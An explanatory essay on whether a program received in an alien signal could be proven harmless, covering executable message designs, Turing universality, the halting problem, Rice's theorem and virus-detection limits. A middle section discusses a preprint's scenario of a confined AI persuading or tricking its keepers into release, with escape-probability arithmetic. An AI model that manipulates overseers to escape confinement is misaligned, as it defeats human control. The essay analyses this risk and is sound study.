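# Can a program received from an alien civilisation be certified as harmless? The computability arguments and the replies

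## What is an executable alien message, and what would decontaminating it mean?

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) is the attempt to detect signals from technological civilisations beyond Earth, mostly with radio telescopes. Astronomers have confirmed no such signal. Several people who have considered what one might contain expect computer programs, which raise a worry that pictures do not raise in the same form, namely what would happen if somebody ran them. Some writers on SETI hold that no analysis could establish beforehand that such a program was harmless. Their most ambitious argument comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can answer.

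### Pictures and programs

Static content is content that a reader gets by laying out or looking up symbols under a fixed rule, without running anything. The usual example is a picture. In *Communicating With Aliens*, the communication systems engineer Brian McConnell (2021) treats a digital image as an array of numbers. To view it, the recipients (the people who hold a copy of the message) have to guess the number of bits per pixel, the order of the bits and one dimension of the array. For example, a stream of 35 one-bit pixels fills a rectangle as either five rows of seven or seven rows of five, and both are quick to try. Humans have sent messages of roughly this sort. The Cosmic Call, which a transmitter in Ukraine beamed at nine stars in 1999 and 2003, began with a 23-page primer on mathematics, science and biology, according to Chorost's *Annotated Cosmic Call Primer*.

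The alternative is to send a procedure. An executable message is a received signal that contains instructions for a computation, so some of its content appears only when the recipients carry them out. A contributor to Edge paraphrases the artificial-intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky as saying that there is one area in which aliens could send the cat itself and not just a picture of it. *Algorithmic communication with extraterrestrial intelligence* contrasts a bitmap image with algorithms whose results vary with their starting conditions and with what the user does. It credits the idea to Minsky, who in 1971 suggested sending an algorithm that generates the Fibonacci series. Unlike a fixed list such as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, the instruction "start with 1 and 1, and keep adding the last two numbers" determines the thousandth number in the series, but the recipients have to do the additions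 to find it.

### How a message could teach a programming language

The recipients would not know the sender's programming language, so the message would have to teach it. McConnell's *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* (2021) describes how it could do this.

The sender starts with a primer in plain, uncompressed symbols and scatters it among the other parts of the transmission. Each new symbol appears in a set of solved examples, with everything known except the symbol itself:

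- 1 ? 1 = 2
- 1 ? 2 = 3
- 2 ? 2 = 4
- 4 ? 0 = 4

The line 2 ? 2 = 4 fits multiplication as well as addition, but the other lines fit only addition, and a few more examples would rule out more unusual operations. The sender can teach the rest of a short vocabulary in the same way. McConnell's list has brackets for grouping, basic arithmetic, comparisons such as "is greater than", branching (if a condition holds do this, otherwise do that), and commands to store a value in memory and read it back.

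One more device turns this vocabulary into a real programming language, namely a way to give a sequence of steps a name and use it again. McConnell's example is the sine function, which arithmetic alone can approximate by adding up terms of a series:

sin x ≈ x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + …

(3! means 3 × 2 × 1, and so on.) Once the message has defined sine, later programs can call it by name without repeating the arithmetic. The sender can then build new functions from existing ones, and even the most elaborate of them ultimately uses only the handful of operations in the primer.

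The most important function in McConnell's scheme is "unpack", which takes a block of encoded data from elsewhere in the transmission and returns it decompressed and with the errors corrected. A question and its answer take eight years to travel to the nearest star system and back, the source drops out of sight as the Earth turns, and the recipients will almost certainly tune in partway through. A sensible sender therefore adds redundancy, so that the recipients can repair damaged stretches without asking for a repeat, and compresses the data to save capacity. McConnell uses heavy JPEG compression to reduce a well-known photograph of the Earth from 27 megabytes to 0.408, losing some detail. But the encoded data looks like a string of random digits, and he thinks the recipients would have almost no chance of guessing the method that produced it, so the sender includes unpack, which the recipients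 can run without understanding why it works.

He has two further reasons. The first is that programs can describe processes in very little data. A simulation of a planetary system adds up the gravitational pulls on each body, moves every body forward by a small step of time, and repeats. The program takes a few kilobytes or tens of kilobytes. Each body needs 48 bytes of starting data (three numbers for position and three for velocity, at eight bytes each), so the program and the data for a thousand bodies fit in under 100 kilobytes. A static table of the same bodies' positions, recorded once a day for a year at the same accuracy, would fill nearly nine megabytes. The second reason is that programs can respond. The recipients can't expect the sender to answer a question in reasonable time, but they can query a program on their own computer and get a reply at once.

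McConnell concludes that it would be surprising if no part of a transmission were algorithmic. That may be too confident, because his reasons assume a sender who wants to pack a lot into a narrow channel. A sender content with a few uncompressed pictures would not need algorithms. One commenter under the essay, a scientific programmer for over 13 years, doubted that anyone could cope with alien software, because he had often struggled with code that he or his colleagues had written only recently. Under McConnell's scheme, however, recipients only have to understand the basic operations to run programs of any complexity. McConnell himself lists it as a risk that people may be able to run a program without understanding how it works or what it is for.

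### CosmicOS, a worked example

Paul Fitzpatrick, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began writing such a message, CosmicOS, in 2005 or 2006 and returned to it in 2014. He modelled it on *Lincos*, a language for talking to extraterrestrials that Hans Freudenthal published in 1960. In *Lincos*, imaginary characters hold conversations about mathematics that also convey vaguer ideas, such as the difference between being helpful and unhelpful. In CosmicOS's *Reboot* (2014), Fitzpatrick recalls wondering what conversations about programs could convey.

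The message uses four symbols: 0, 1, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. It starts by counting, in runs of 1s that grow by one each time. Readers can catch their mistakes because every complete statement is true under the rules of the language, so a wrong guess about an operator will eventually make some statement false. The message introduces the first operators through examples alone, and most later ones through examples and a definition based on earlier material. It moves from arithmetic and logic to functions and simulated logic circuits, and ends with a tiny game. One version has 272,615 symbols. A later one, in CosmicOS's *Coding for contact*, has 303,242 and compresses to about 25 kilobytes, a sixteenth the size of McConnell's smallest photograph.

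McConnell reasons that any civilisation able to signal between stars must do astronomy, and must therefore understand photographs. In CosmicOS's *Sending the lambda calculus into deep space*, Fitzpatrick, who worked on machine vision, doubts that anyone knows how much perception might vary, so he avoids relying on two-dimensional images. His readers therefore need a computer or enormous patience. He accepts this because he thinks they could hardly have detected the message without good hardware.

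He also points out that a reader can understand the code at two levels, by working through its details or by treating it as a black box and learning from examples what it does. The difference matters for safety, because someone who has followed the details may be able to say what the code will do in untried cases, whereas someone who has only experimented knows just what it did in the cases they tried. No alien has read CosmicOS, so it is evidence that a person can write an executable message, but not that an alien could follow one.

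### Why one interpreter can run any program

Nothing in such a message runs by itself. Another commenter under McConnell's essay pointed out that alien code would not use the instruction codes of terrestrial processors, and so could not act as a virus on arrival. The recipients would therefore have to build an interpreter first, meaning a program or machine that carries out the message's instructions. Limiting the interpreter to a few simple operations would not protect them, as a result from 1936 shows.

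In *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wanted to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules on paper. The result, now called a Turing machine, has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine reads one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* has two states. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it prints 010101… and never stops.

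Turing then showed how to write any such table as a single whole number. He wrote a state as D followed by one or more As, and a symbol as D followed by some number of Cs, with D alone for a blank. The rule "in state 1, on a blank square, write 0, move right and enter state 2" becomes DADDCRDAA, and replacing each letter with a digit gives 313325311. Writing all the rules in a row, with a 7 after each, gives one long number that describes the whole machine, so any channel that can carry a number can also carry a program.

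His next step was a universal machine, a single Turing machine that can do the work of any other. Its tape begins with the coded rules of some machine M. The universal machine reads M's current state and symbol, compares them with each coded rule until it finds the one that applies, writes out M's next situation, and starts again. It does all this by copying and comparing strings of letters, and it handles M's program and M's data as the same kind of text. An interpreter on an ordinary computer is a universal machine in this sense. The programming textbook from Source Academy explains that an interpreter takes in a description of a machine and imitates it, and that the user's program is the interpreter's data.

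McConnell's little language has branching, memory and repetition, which together are enough to express a universal machine. Computer scientists call such a language Turing-complete. Once the recipients have built an interpreter for it, a sender can have them run a program from a very different computer by writing a universal machine in the little language and sending it with the foreign program in coded form. The interpreter runs the universal machine, which runs the foreign program. CosmicOS already works this way. It includes a model of a Turing machine and a minimal interpreter for compiled Java code. Most computer scientists also accept the Church-Turing thesis, which holds that some Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by following definite rules. If the thesis is right, a sender could express any such procedure in the little language.

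A machine needs very few commands to be able to run any program. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, counts six for a Turing machine and four for a variant, the Wang machine. He adds that the recipients would not have to build the alien computer, because they could imitate it on one of their own. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete* catalogues software that can run arbitrary programs even though its designers never meant it to. Universality does not take account of limits on time and memory. A program may take far too long on a simple machine, and Turing's definition gives the machine an endless tape, which no real computer has. These limits matter a good deal when the question is about a particular program on a particular computer.

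### Three things decontamination could mean

Carrigan, one of the first to write about hostile programs in SETI signals, asked in the title of an article whether the signals might need to be decontaminated. Broadly, to decontaminate a message is to examine or alter it until someone can declare it harmless. But people who use the word may mean any of three different jobs.

Decontaminating a message may mean proving, without changing it, that the program it contains will do nothing harmful, whatever input it gets. To do this, the recipients need a definition of harm precise enough to reason about and a way to work out from the program's text everything it might do.

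They may mean removal, in which the recipients cut out or rewrite the dangerous part and keep the rest, much as antivirus software repairs an infected file. The commenter who mentioned instruction codes proposed a crude version, in which the recipients of a signal containing both compressed and uncompressed material could leave the compressed material alone. More selective removal is harder. In a message like CosmicOS, later definitions depend on earlier ones, so deleting a function may break or change whatever uses it. The recipients would also need some reason to believe they had found all of the harmful part, and if what remains is still a program, they would again face the problem of proving it harmless.

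Or they may mean containment, in which the recipients prevent the program from hurting anyone, however malicious it is, for instance by running it on a computer with no connection to any other (a sandbox, in computer security). This requires no knowledge of the program, but the recipients must know a great deal about the sandbox and the people with access to it. The same commenter favoured containment, and thought the real danger might come from someone who deliberately got round the precautions.

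A program that has been proved harmless needs no sandbox, but a perfect sandbox would prevent damage even from a dangerous program. The computability argument is against proof, so even if it succeeds, it does not settle whether containment works. The main question is therefore whether people with a copy of an executable message could establish, by studying it, that running it would do no harm.

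## Who says decontamination is impossible, and on what grounds?

The idea that a radio message could carry a dangerous program appeared in fiction before SETI research. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC serial co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, scientists build a computer from instructions in an alien signal, and the computer sets out to take over humanity. *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) follows the theme from there to recent television. According to Turchin's *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar program in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. The program promises its owner new opportunities, then copies itself and uses the planet's resources to send itself to other planets.

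### Carrigan's request

According to the SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005), Richard Carrigan, a particle physicist at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory in Illinois, first asked SETI researchers to take precautions at a conference in 2002, using the treatment of the first Moon rocks in 1969 as his model. The abstract of the published version, *The Ultimate Hacker* (Carrigan, 2004), describes biological contamination from space as a remote but recognised possibility and adds that signals might also contain harmful information. It mentions the main objection, that the peculiarities of terrestrial computers form "an impenetrable firewall" against alien code, and suggests ways to test that objection and to decontaminate signals. In 2004, Carrigan therefore thought decontamination should be done and presumably that it was possible.

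He thought some signals needed less care than others. In a 2003 Space.com article, which survives as a simplified repost on NBC News Clone titled *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, he suggested that a beacon repeating less than 100 kilobytes every ten seconds or so would need few precautions. He worried more about something like a galactic library. The sender would almost certainly compress it, and would therefore have to include the decompression algorithm.

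However, size is a poor guide to danger. The longer version of CosmicOS is a complete programming language, yet it takes up about 76 kilobytes at two bits per symbol, well below Carrigan's limit.

Carrigan's second article, *Do potential SETI signals need to be decontaminated?*, appeared in Acta Astronautica in 2006. Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) summarises his estimates of how much space different kinds of information need. A desktop operating system of the time took about one gigabyte, and an education through graduate school might take between one and ten. Sending this much takes few resources, and Carrigan thought a message could easily be so large that its readers would not see what it was for. This is a practical difficulty, because a longer message takes longer to inspect, but it does not prove that inspection must fail, and Carrigan did not claim that it does.

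### The 2018 preprint

In a three-page 2018 preprint, *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible*, Michael Hippke of Sonneberg Observatory in Germany and John Learned, a physicist at the University of Hawaii, argued that nobody could decontaminate a complex message with certainty.

Hippke and Learned begin with messages that they think people could study safely, at least technically. Their example is the SETI Decrypt Challenge, a puzzle in the form of a mock alien message 1,902,341 bits long. This number is the product of three primes, 7 × 359 × 757, so the bits fit only a few grids. Once somebody recognises them as an image, people can print it and do the rest of the work on paper, which can't run a virus. The image or text could still do harm through its meaning, for instance by announcing that the senders will blow up the Sun tomorrow.

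Hippke and Learned next argue that complex messages need a computer. They concede that people could in principle examine any message on paper, but say that large diagrams, long equations and algorithms would make this impractical. Their example is the opening of an imagined proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. It is hard to read as source code for TeX, a typesetting system, but easy to read in print. They add that TeX is Turing-complete and conclude that such a message is "in fact code" and may contain a virus.

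But displaying equations doesn't require a language as powerful as TeX. TeX can express any program because it has commands for defining new commands and for making choices, and neither is needed to put a numerator above a denominator. Recipients who had worked out an alien notation for equations could write their own program that lays out fractions and exponents and ignores everything else.

Their other example is better. If the sender has compressed the message and enclosed the decompression algorithm, as both Carrigan and McConnell expect, somebody has to carry out billions of steps that the sender chose, and no one could do that by hand. (Whether this really obliges the recipients to run alien code is a separate question.)

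Hippke and Learned also argue that containment would fail. They imagine an artificial intelligence (AI) running on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs that its keepers can set off remotely. They cite earlier research on confining AI to argue that a sufficiently intelligent program could still persuade or trick people into releasing it.

The argument assumes that the message contains a program of that kind and that the keepers talk to it. Hippke and Learned acknowledge the second assumption and defend it by saying that running the program would have no benefit without a conversation. That is true of an artificial librarian, but not of most of the programs McConnell describes. People could get photographs from his "unpack" function, or planetary positions from his simulation, without a conversation.

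### Does a small chance of escape always add up?

In the last step, Hippke and Learned claim that if the chance of escape in any single period is not zero, the AI will be free at some point. They give no figures. The claim is false as stated, but a slightly stronger assumption would make it true.

Let pₙ be the chance that the program escapes in year n, given that it has not escaped before. The chance that it is still confined after N years is

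(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

If every pₙ is 1%, this is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times. The chance of an escape is 63% within a century and more than 99% within five centuries, and it approaches certainty as the years go on. This is the case that Hippke and Learned seem to have in mind. But "not zero" allows the yearly chance to fall, and then the result depends on how fast it falls:

| Chance of escape in year n | Chance of escape at some time, if the experiment never ends |
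|---|---|
| 1% every year | 100% |
| 1/(n + 1), so 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 … | 100% |
| 1/(n + 1)², so 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 … | 50% |
| 1% in the first year, then half the previous year's chance | just under 2% |

In the third row, for example, the chance that the program is still confined after N years is (N + 2)/(2N + 2), which falls toward one half but never reaches it. The first two years are dangerous, but the later years add so little risk that half of all such experiments would never end in an escape.

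As long as no single year makes escape certain, the program is bound to escape eventually if and only if the yearly chances of escape add up to infinity. For any chance p, 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so the chance that the program is still confined is at most e raised to minus the sum of the chances so far. If that sum grows without limit, the chance of confinement shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the chances remaining after some year add up to less than one. The chance of escape after that year can't exceed their total, so the program has some chance of never getting out.

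The yearly chance might fall if the keepers learned from experience and improved their safeguards, or rise if they grew careless or came to like the program. The preprint does not settle which would happen.

The keepers could also limit the risk by ending the experiment. If the chance of escape is 1% a year, a program that runs for ten years and is then erased has a 9.6% chance of escaping. If the chance is one in a million per day, a thirty-day run carries a risk of about 0.003%. Hippke and Learned's own setup allows for an ending, since the keepers may detonate their bombs at any time. They argue that no government could hold the program forever, because democracies answer to public opinion and dictatorships fall, but this does not apply to a government that destroys its only copy after a month.

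If many people have recorded a signal, someone else can restart the program after the first group stops, so the risky years may never end. But Hippke and Learned have a separate argument for that case, which is that containment is impossible once a message has arrived repeatedly and perhaps reached amateurs. They need the argument about repeated chances only when a small, secretive group holds the message, and such a group is in the best position to stop running the program.

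### What the preprint leaves out

Decontamination can mean proving that a program is harmless, removing the harmful part, or containing the whole program. Nearly all of the reasoning in Hippke and Learned's preprint is about containment, but their conclusion is about proof: people cannot assess in advance the technical risks of anything more complex than plain text or easily printed images. They go from saying that such a message needs a computer to saying that it must be contained, without considering that a computer could analyse the program's text without running it, as programmers routinely do with terrestrial software.

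Anyone arguing against that possibility would have to explain why such study must fail, and computability theory is the obvious place to look for a reason. The halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of the function that a program computes. Hippke and Learned mention neither result. Their one reference to computability is the remark that TeX is Turing-complete, which means that a message in TeX could contain any program but doesn't show that identifying the program would be impossible.

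Hippke and Learned's advice is also milder than their title. According to the abstract, complex messages "would need to be destroyed in the risk averse case". In the conclusion, they describe the risk as very small and the potential benefit as very large, and they "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message. These statements are compatible because the first applies only to people who will not accept any risk. But if an AI is bound to escape in the end, the overall risk can be very small only if hostile senders are rare or an escape would usually do little harm. Hippke and Learned suggest that malicious senders may indeed be rare, but don't estimate how rare. A reader of *Malware from Space* (2018), a blog post in which the security specialist Bruce Schneier shared the abstract, asked what should be weighed against a very small chance of a terrible outcome. Hippke and Learned weigh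 it against the potential benefit, which might include joining a galactic network, but they don't estimate the size of that benefit either.

### Who makes the computability argument?

A reader named Clive Robinson makes the argument explicitly in a comment further down the same page. He considers the preprint's claim that a message cannot be decontaminated "provably right", and separates it from the claim that the message could threaten humanity's existence. He reasons that all Turing machines are equivalent and that none can tell whether it is running malicious code. As with the halting problem, he says, you can't show whether a piece of code is malicious.

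Robinson states the computability argument most plainly, but he is less alarmed than the authors he is defending. He does not think the second claim follows from the first. In his view, an isolated program cannot directly hurt anyone, and information could cross the barrier and do damage only if people helped it. He concludes that the real threat would be human failings.

He also states it more strongly than the theorems justify. They rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but not a correct answer about one program. For example, people can easily show that a program that prints the number 7 and stops will do nothing else. The argument depends more on whether the step from all programs to one message can be repaired than on anything in the preprint.

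Other SETI writers come close to the computability argument but do not make it. In his essay, McConnell compares alien programs that nobody understands to machine-learning systems, where an outside observer cannot predict the response to a new situation. The astronomer Michael Garrett reports a similar warning from McConnell's *The Alien Communication Handbook* (2021) about a message carrying something like a large language model, which would be valuable but unpredictable once somebody ran it. But a program may be unpredictable only because its readers have not studied it enough, whereas the theorems concern a limit that more study would not remove.

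None of these writers gives a fuller statement of the argument, though one may exist in print. The argument is therefore best understood as assembled from computer science, which fills a gap that Hippke and Learned left open. It should be judged by the theorems rather than by the weaknesses of the preprint.

### The objection that alien code would not run here

The most common reply to Carrigan, and later to Hippke and Learned, is that alien software would not work on terrestrial computers. Seth Shostak, an astronomer at the SETI Institute, calls this a "compatibility problem". In *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet*, Shostak (2018) compares an alien virus with an attempt to sabotage a neighbour's new laptop using programs for the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. Malicious software on Earth depends on detailed knowledge of its target. Stuxnet, for example, the virus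 that damaged Iranian centrifuges, attacked Windows. Shostak estimated in 2018 that aliens more than 40 light-years away would not know that we have personal computers, and that those more than 80 light-years away would not know that we have computers at all.

Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security expert, had already tried to quantify the objection in 2005. His paper *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis* considers a buffer overflow, an attack that sends a program more data than fits in the memory set aside for it. If the program doesn't check the length of the data, the excess spills into neighbouring memory and can overwrite the address of the instruction the program should execute next. An attacker who knows the memory layout can replace that address with the address of their own code.

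Leech generously assumes the aliens know that we use binary, group bits into eights and have roughly 32-bit machines. They would still have to guess the layout, for which he assumes 10⁸ possibilities, and the right address, for which he assumes 10⁹, making 10¹⁷ combinations. Sending them all at 100 kilobits a second, the rate Carrigan had assumed, would take about 80 million years.

This only gets the computer to start executing the aliens' data. The data must also be a working program for a processor the aliens have never seen, and must be able to spread to other machines. Leech allows 800 bytes for this program and puts the overall chance of success for one attempt at about 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸. The inputs are guesses, and his arithmetic is imprecise, since the number of possible 800-byte sequences is nearer 10¹⁹²⁷ than the 10²⁰⁰⁰ he gives. Correcting this error makes no practical difference, because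 the chance would still be negligible.

Leech is convincing about the case he tests, and it was one that people worried about. iTnews' *ET could hack internet* reported Carrigan's fear that signals could infect the computers of volunteers running SETI@home, a screensaver that searched radio data for signs of intelligence. Those volunteers did not intend to run an alien program, so one could have run only by accident.

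An executable message of the kind McConnell describes is different, because the recipients run it deliberately. The sender doesn't need to know anything about Windows, because the recipients' own interpreter runs the code on whatever computer they have. A reader of Centauri Dreams drew this distinction in 2006. He thought it unfortunate that Carrigan had talked mainly about viruses, since a virus has to exploit a particular weakness in a particular kind of computer. If a signal did work as a virus, he argued, that would be good evidence that it came from Earth. He found the idea of an interstellar Trojan horse more coherent, since the message could describe an arbitrary computer and include the code for it. In Turchin's later version, the message consists of a description of a computer, a program for it, and a bait.

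Leech's figure of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁸ therefore does not apply to such a message, which works only if the recipients can follow its instructions and choose to do so. His reasoning may still apply if the program has to break out of its interpreter, because the sender knew nothing about the machine running the interpreter. But he stresses that his aliens fail partly because they never learn the results of their attempts. A program already running on Earth could get feedback immediately if its interpreter allowed it.

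Shostak's second objection, also from 2003, is that radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which would blur any detailed message into "digital goo". He allowed that this was less true of searches for laser flashes. Averaging protects the computers that do the searching, but after a detection astronomers would point more suitable receivers at the signal to find out whether it contained a message.

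### Garrett's position in 2026

Michael Garrett directs the Jodrell Bank Centre for Astrophysics in Manchester and chairs the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics. He also led the group that revised the SETI community's declaration of principles in 2026, so he has some influence over what would happen after a detection. In January he told Cooper that concern about harmful messages was "legitimate". People might study a download in quarantine, with no network connections, but he thought there would probably always be some risk that somebody would connect it.

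In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) discusses what he calls information-rich technosignatures, signals from which people could recover data, images or machine-readable content. He describes the preprint by Hippke and Learned as the strongest form of the argument that such a message might be hazardous. He calls his own view "more measured" and prefers careful stewardship to any presumption that a message should go unread. He thinks the most immediate dangers are that people might misunderstand harmless information or act on a wrong decoding. He considers a third danger, the execution of instructions that nobody understands, more speculative, and none of the three requires a hostile sender.

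Garrett wants openness to remain the default, and believes that secrecy carries greater risks than disclosure. He acknowledges that nobody can recall data once copies have spread, and that people may have to decide whether to release it before they understand it. In most realistic cases, he expects the raw data, or the means of recording it, to be widely available before anyone knows the signal contains a message. If so, a government that wanted to destroy a complex message might discover what it had only after others had copies.

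Garrett disputes what people should do about the lack of certainty, but does not try to refute the claim that certainty is impossible. He is closer to Hippke and Learned here than his contrast suggests, since they too want the message read. He could accept that nobody will ever prove an alien program harmless and still recommend publishing it, studying it and being very careful about who runs it.

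## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove about checking programs?

To certify an alien program as harmless, the recipients would ideally use a checker, a procedure that takes any program as input and always stops with a verdict of safe or unsafe. Computability theory shows that no checker gives the right verdict on every program. The proof starts from the question of whether a program ever stops.

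### The halting problem

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. The answer is obvious for some programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to repeat that instruction never stops.

The usual proof, which Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out in a paragraph, assumes that such a procedure exists and derives a contradiction. Call the procedure stops(p, x). It takes the text of a program p and an input x, always finishes, and returns "yes" if p would eventually stop on x and "no" if p would run forever. A program can take another program's text as its input, or even its own, just as a word counter can count the words in its own source code. Anyone who had stops could therefore write this:

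```
contrary(p):
    if stops(p, p) = yes, loop forever
    otherwise, stop
```

Given a program p, contrary calls stops(p, p) to check whether p would stop with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. Suppose somebody runs contrary on its own text. If it stops, stops(contrary, contrary) must have returned "no", which was wrong because "no" means that contrary runs forever on that input. If it runs forever, stops must have returned "yes", which was also wrong. Every step of contrary except the call to stops is easy to program, so the procedure stops can't exist.

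The argument works only if `stops` always returns an answer. Suppose a procedure is right whenever it answers but sometimes runs forever without answering. If `contrary` calls this procedure and the call never returns, `contrary` stays on its first line and runs forever. The procedure has made no mistake, because it gave no answer.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that the proof works for essentially any notion of computation, so changing the programming language doesn't help. Settling on one interpreter doesn't help either. They note that the logician Martin Davis, who introduced the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book, stated it for a single fixed machine with varying starting conditions. If that machine is universal, its halting problem is exactly as hard as the general one. So if recipients feed messages as data to one universal interpreter, no algorithm can decide for every possible message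 whether the interpreter will halt.

Hamkins and Nenu found neither the halting problem nor this proof in Turing's 1936 paper, which many textbooks credit for the result. Turing designed his machines to print the digits of a number forever, so he had no reason to ask whether they stopped. The self-referential argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene. Lucas (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about who deserves credit in *The origins of the halting problem*. In 1965 Christopher Strachey published a short version of the proof for programs in CPL, a predecessor of C. According to the blogger egdaylight, several people disputed it in the same journal.

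### From stopping to a forbidden action

Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. Replacing "print a given symbol" with an action the recipients want to forbid, such as sending data over a network, gives a simple version of the safety question they would ask about an alien program.

The modern proof is a reduction, which shows that solving one problem would solve another already known to be unsolvable. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker for X, called performsX(p), which always finishes and returns "yes" exactly when program p would at some point perform X. Take any program T and any input x, and write a wrapper around them:

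```
wrapper:
    run T on x
    do X
```

If T stops on x, the wrapper goes on to its second line and performs X. If T runs forever, the wrapper never gets to its second line. The wrapper therefore performs X exactly when T stops, and the owner of the checker can solve the halting problem:

```
stops(T, x):
    write out the text of the wrapper for T and x
    return performsX(wrapper)
```

The procedure writes out the wrapper's text and passes it to the checker without running it. The checker always finishes, so stops always finishes too, even when T would not. Since stops can't exist, performsX can't exist either.

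This argument has a gap, because T might itself perform X and then run forever. The wrapper would then perform X even though T never stops. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans closes this gap for a checker that looks for programs that infect files. Before wrapping T, he rewrites it so that everything it would write to a file goes to a temporary copy, which the computer later destroys. The rewritten T stops in the same cases as before but cannot infect anything. (His final formula has a stray "not" that reverses the answer, but the argument works without it.) Another way to close the gap is to choose T only from Turing machines, which can do nothing except write on their own tapes. The halting problem is already undecidable for them.

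For example, suppose T goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, and this is still unproven. The wrapper around T is only a few lines long, and anyone with a perfect checker could settle the conjecture by running the checker on that wrapper.

The proof assumes only that a program can do X, which could be as innocent as printing the letter A. The difficulty arises because a programmer can put any computation before the forbidden step. It therefore doesn't depend on the vagueness of "harm" or the cunning of whoever wrote the program.

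### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to a much larger class of questions. A program given an input either returns a result or runs forever, and the function it computes specifies which result, if any, each input gives. In modern terms, Rice's theorem is that if at least one program computes a function with a given property, and at least one computes a function without it, then no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has that property.

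Rice's theorem applies to any property of programs that meets two conditions. The property must be non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others do not. It must also depend only on the function a program computes, so if two programs give the same results on all inputs, either both have the property or neither does.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, stated this for the set of all values that a program can output, and his proof takes a longer route than the usual modern one, which needs only another wrapper. Consider a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that its function lacks the property. (If it has the property, use the opposite property instead, since a checker for one becomes a checker for the other when its answers are swapped.) Because the property is non-trivial, some program g computes a function that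 has it. For any T and x, write:

```
wrapper2(y):
    run T on x
    return g(y)
```

If T stops on x, wrapper2 returns the same results as g, so its function has the property. If T runs forever, wrapper2 never returns anything, so its function lacks the property. A checker for the property would again solve the halting problem.

The second condition excludes a good deal of what people might want to know about a program:

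| Question about a program | What it concerns | Can one procedure answer it for every program? |
|---|---|---|
| Does its text contain the instruction for X? | Text | Yes, by reading the text |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps on input 5? | Running time | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it return any result on input 5? | Function | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Does it return 0 on every input? | Function | No, by Rice's theorem |
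| Does it ever perform X? | What it does while running | No, by the first wrapper |

The last question is the one that matters for safety, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it directly. One program may return the number 4, while another sends the contents of a disk over a network and then returns the number 4. They compute the same function, but only one performs the forbidden action. Similarly, a program that performs X and then runs forever computes the same function as one that only runs forever, because neither returns a result. We can bring actions under the theorem by redefining a program's result to include a record of everything it did, but the first wrapper gives the answer without this step.

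After explaining that his theorem rules out a general method, Rice added that "of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

### Viruses

Computer scientists applied these arguments to hostile software long before anyone worried about hostile signals. Fred Cohen defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. He had the idea in November 1983 and built a working virus in eight hours. In each of five trials on a Unix computer, it gave him full rights over the system in less than an hour.

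Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, then asked whether a program could recognise every virus by examining its text. Suppose that D is a perfect detector, and consider this program, which he called a contradictory virus:

```
contradictory-virus:
    if D(contradictory-virus) = "not a virus", infect another program
    otherwise, infect nothing
```

If D classifies the program as a virus, the program infects nothing and so is not a virus. If D classifies it as harmless, it infects another program. Either way, D is wrong. The argument has the same structure as the halting proof, with infection in place of stopping, so it can be made without mentioning the halting problem.

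Cohen also argued that precise detection by behaviour is undecidable. A compiler counts as a virus under his definition if it compiles a new version of itself, and whether it does so depends on its input. Predicting an infection would therefore require judging the input by its appearance, which brings back the original problem. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a detector that watches a program's behaviour and disrupts malicious actions could not be perfect, provided that someone can define malicious behaviour precisely enough. They disagree less than it seems, because Cohen is concerned with distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate uses of the same operation, while Evans assumes that someone has already made that distinction.

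However, in *Computer Viruses*, the journal version of this work, Cohen (1987) observed that for any particular virus there is a detection scheme that can catch it. The virus in his first example writes 1234567 on the first line of each file it infects, so a detector only has to look for that number. An attacker who knows this can change the mark to 123456, and the defender then needs a new detector.

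This reassurance depends on what counts as one virus. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2009), a repost of Chess and White's 2000 paper, describes a single virus that no algorithm can detect without error. Each copy contains a small subroutine and spreads only if the subroutine returns "false". When a copy spreads, it replaces the subroutine in its offspring with a random program. Any detector could therefore eventually become the subroutine in some copy and examine that copy. If the detector flags the copy as the virus, the copy exits without spreading, so it isn't an instance of the virus. If the detector clears it, the copy spreads.

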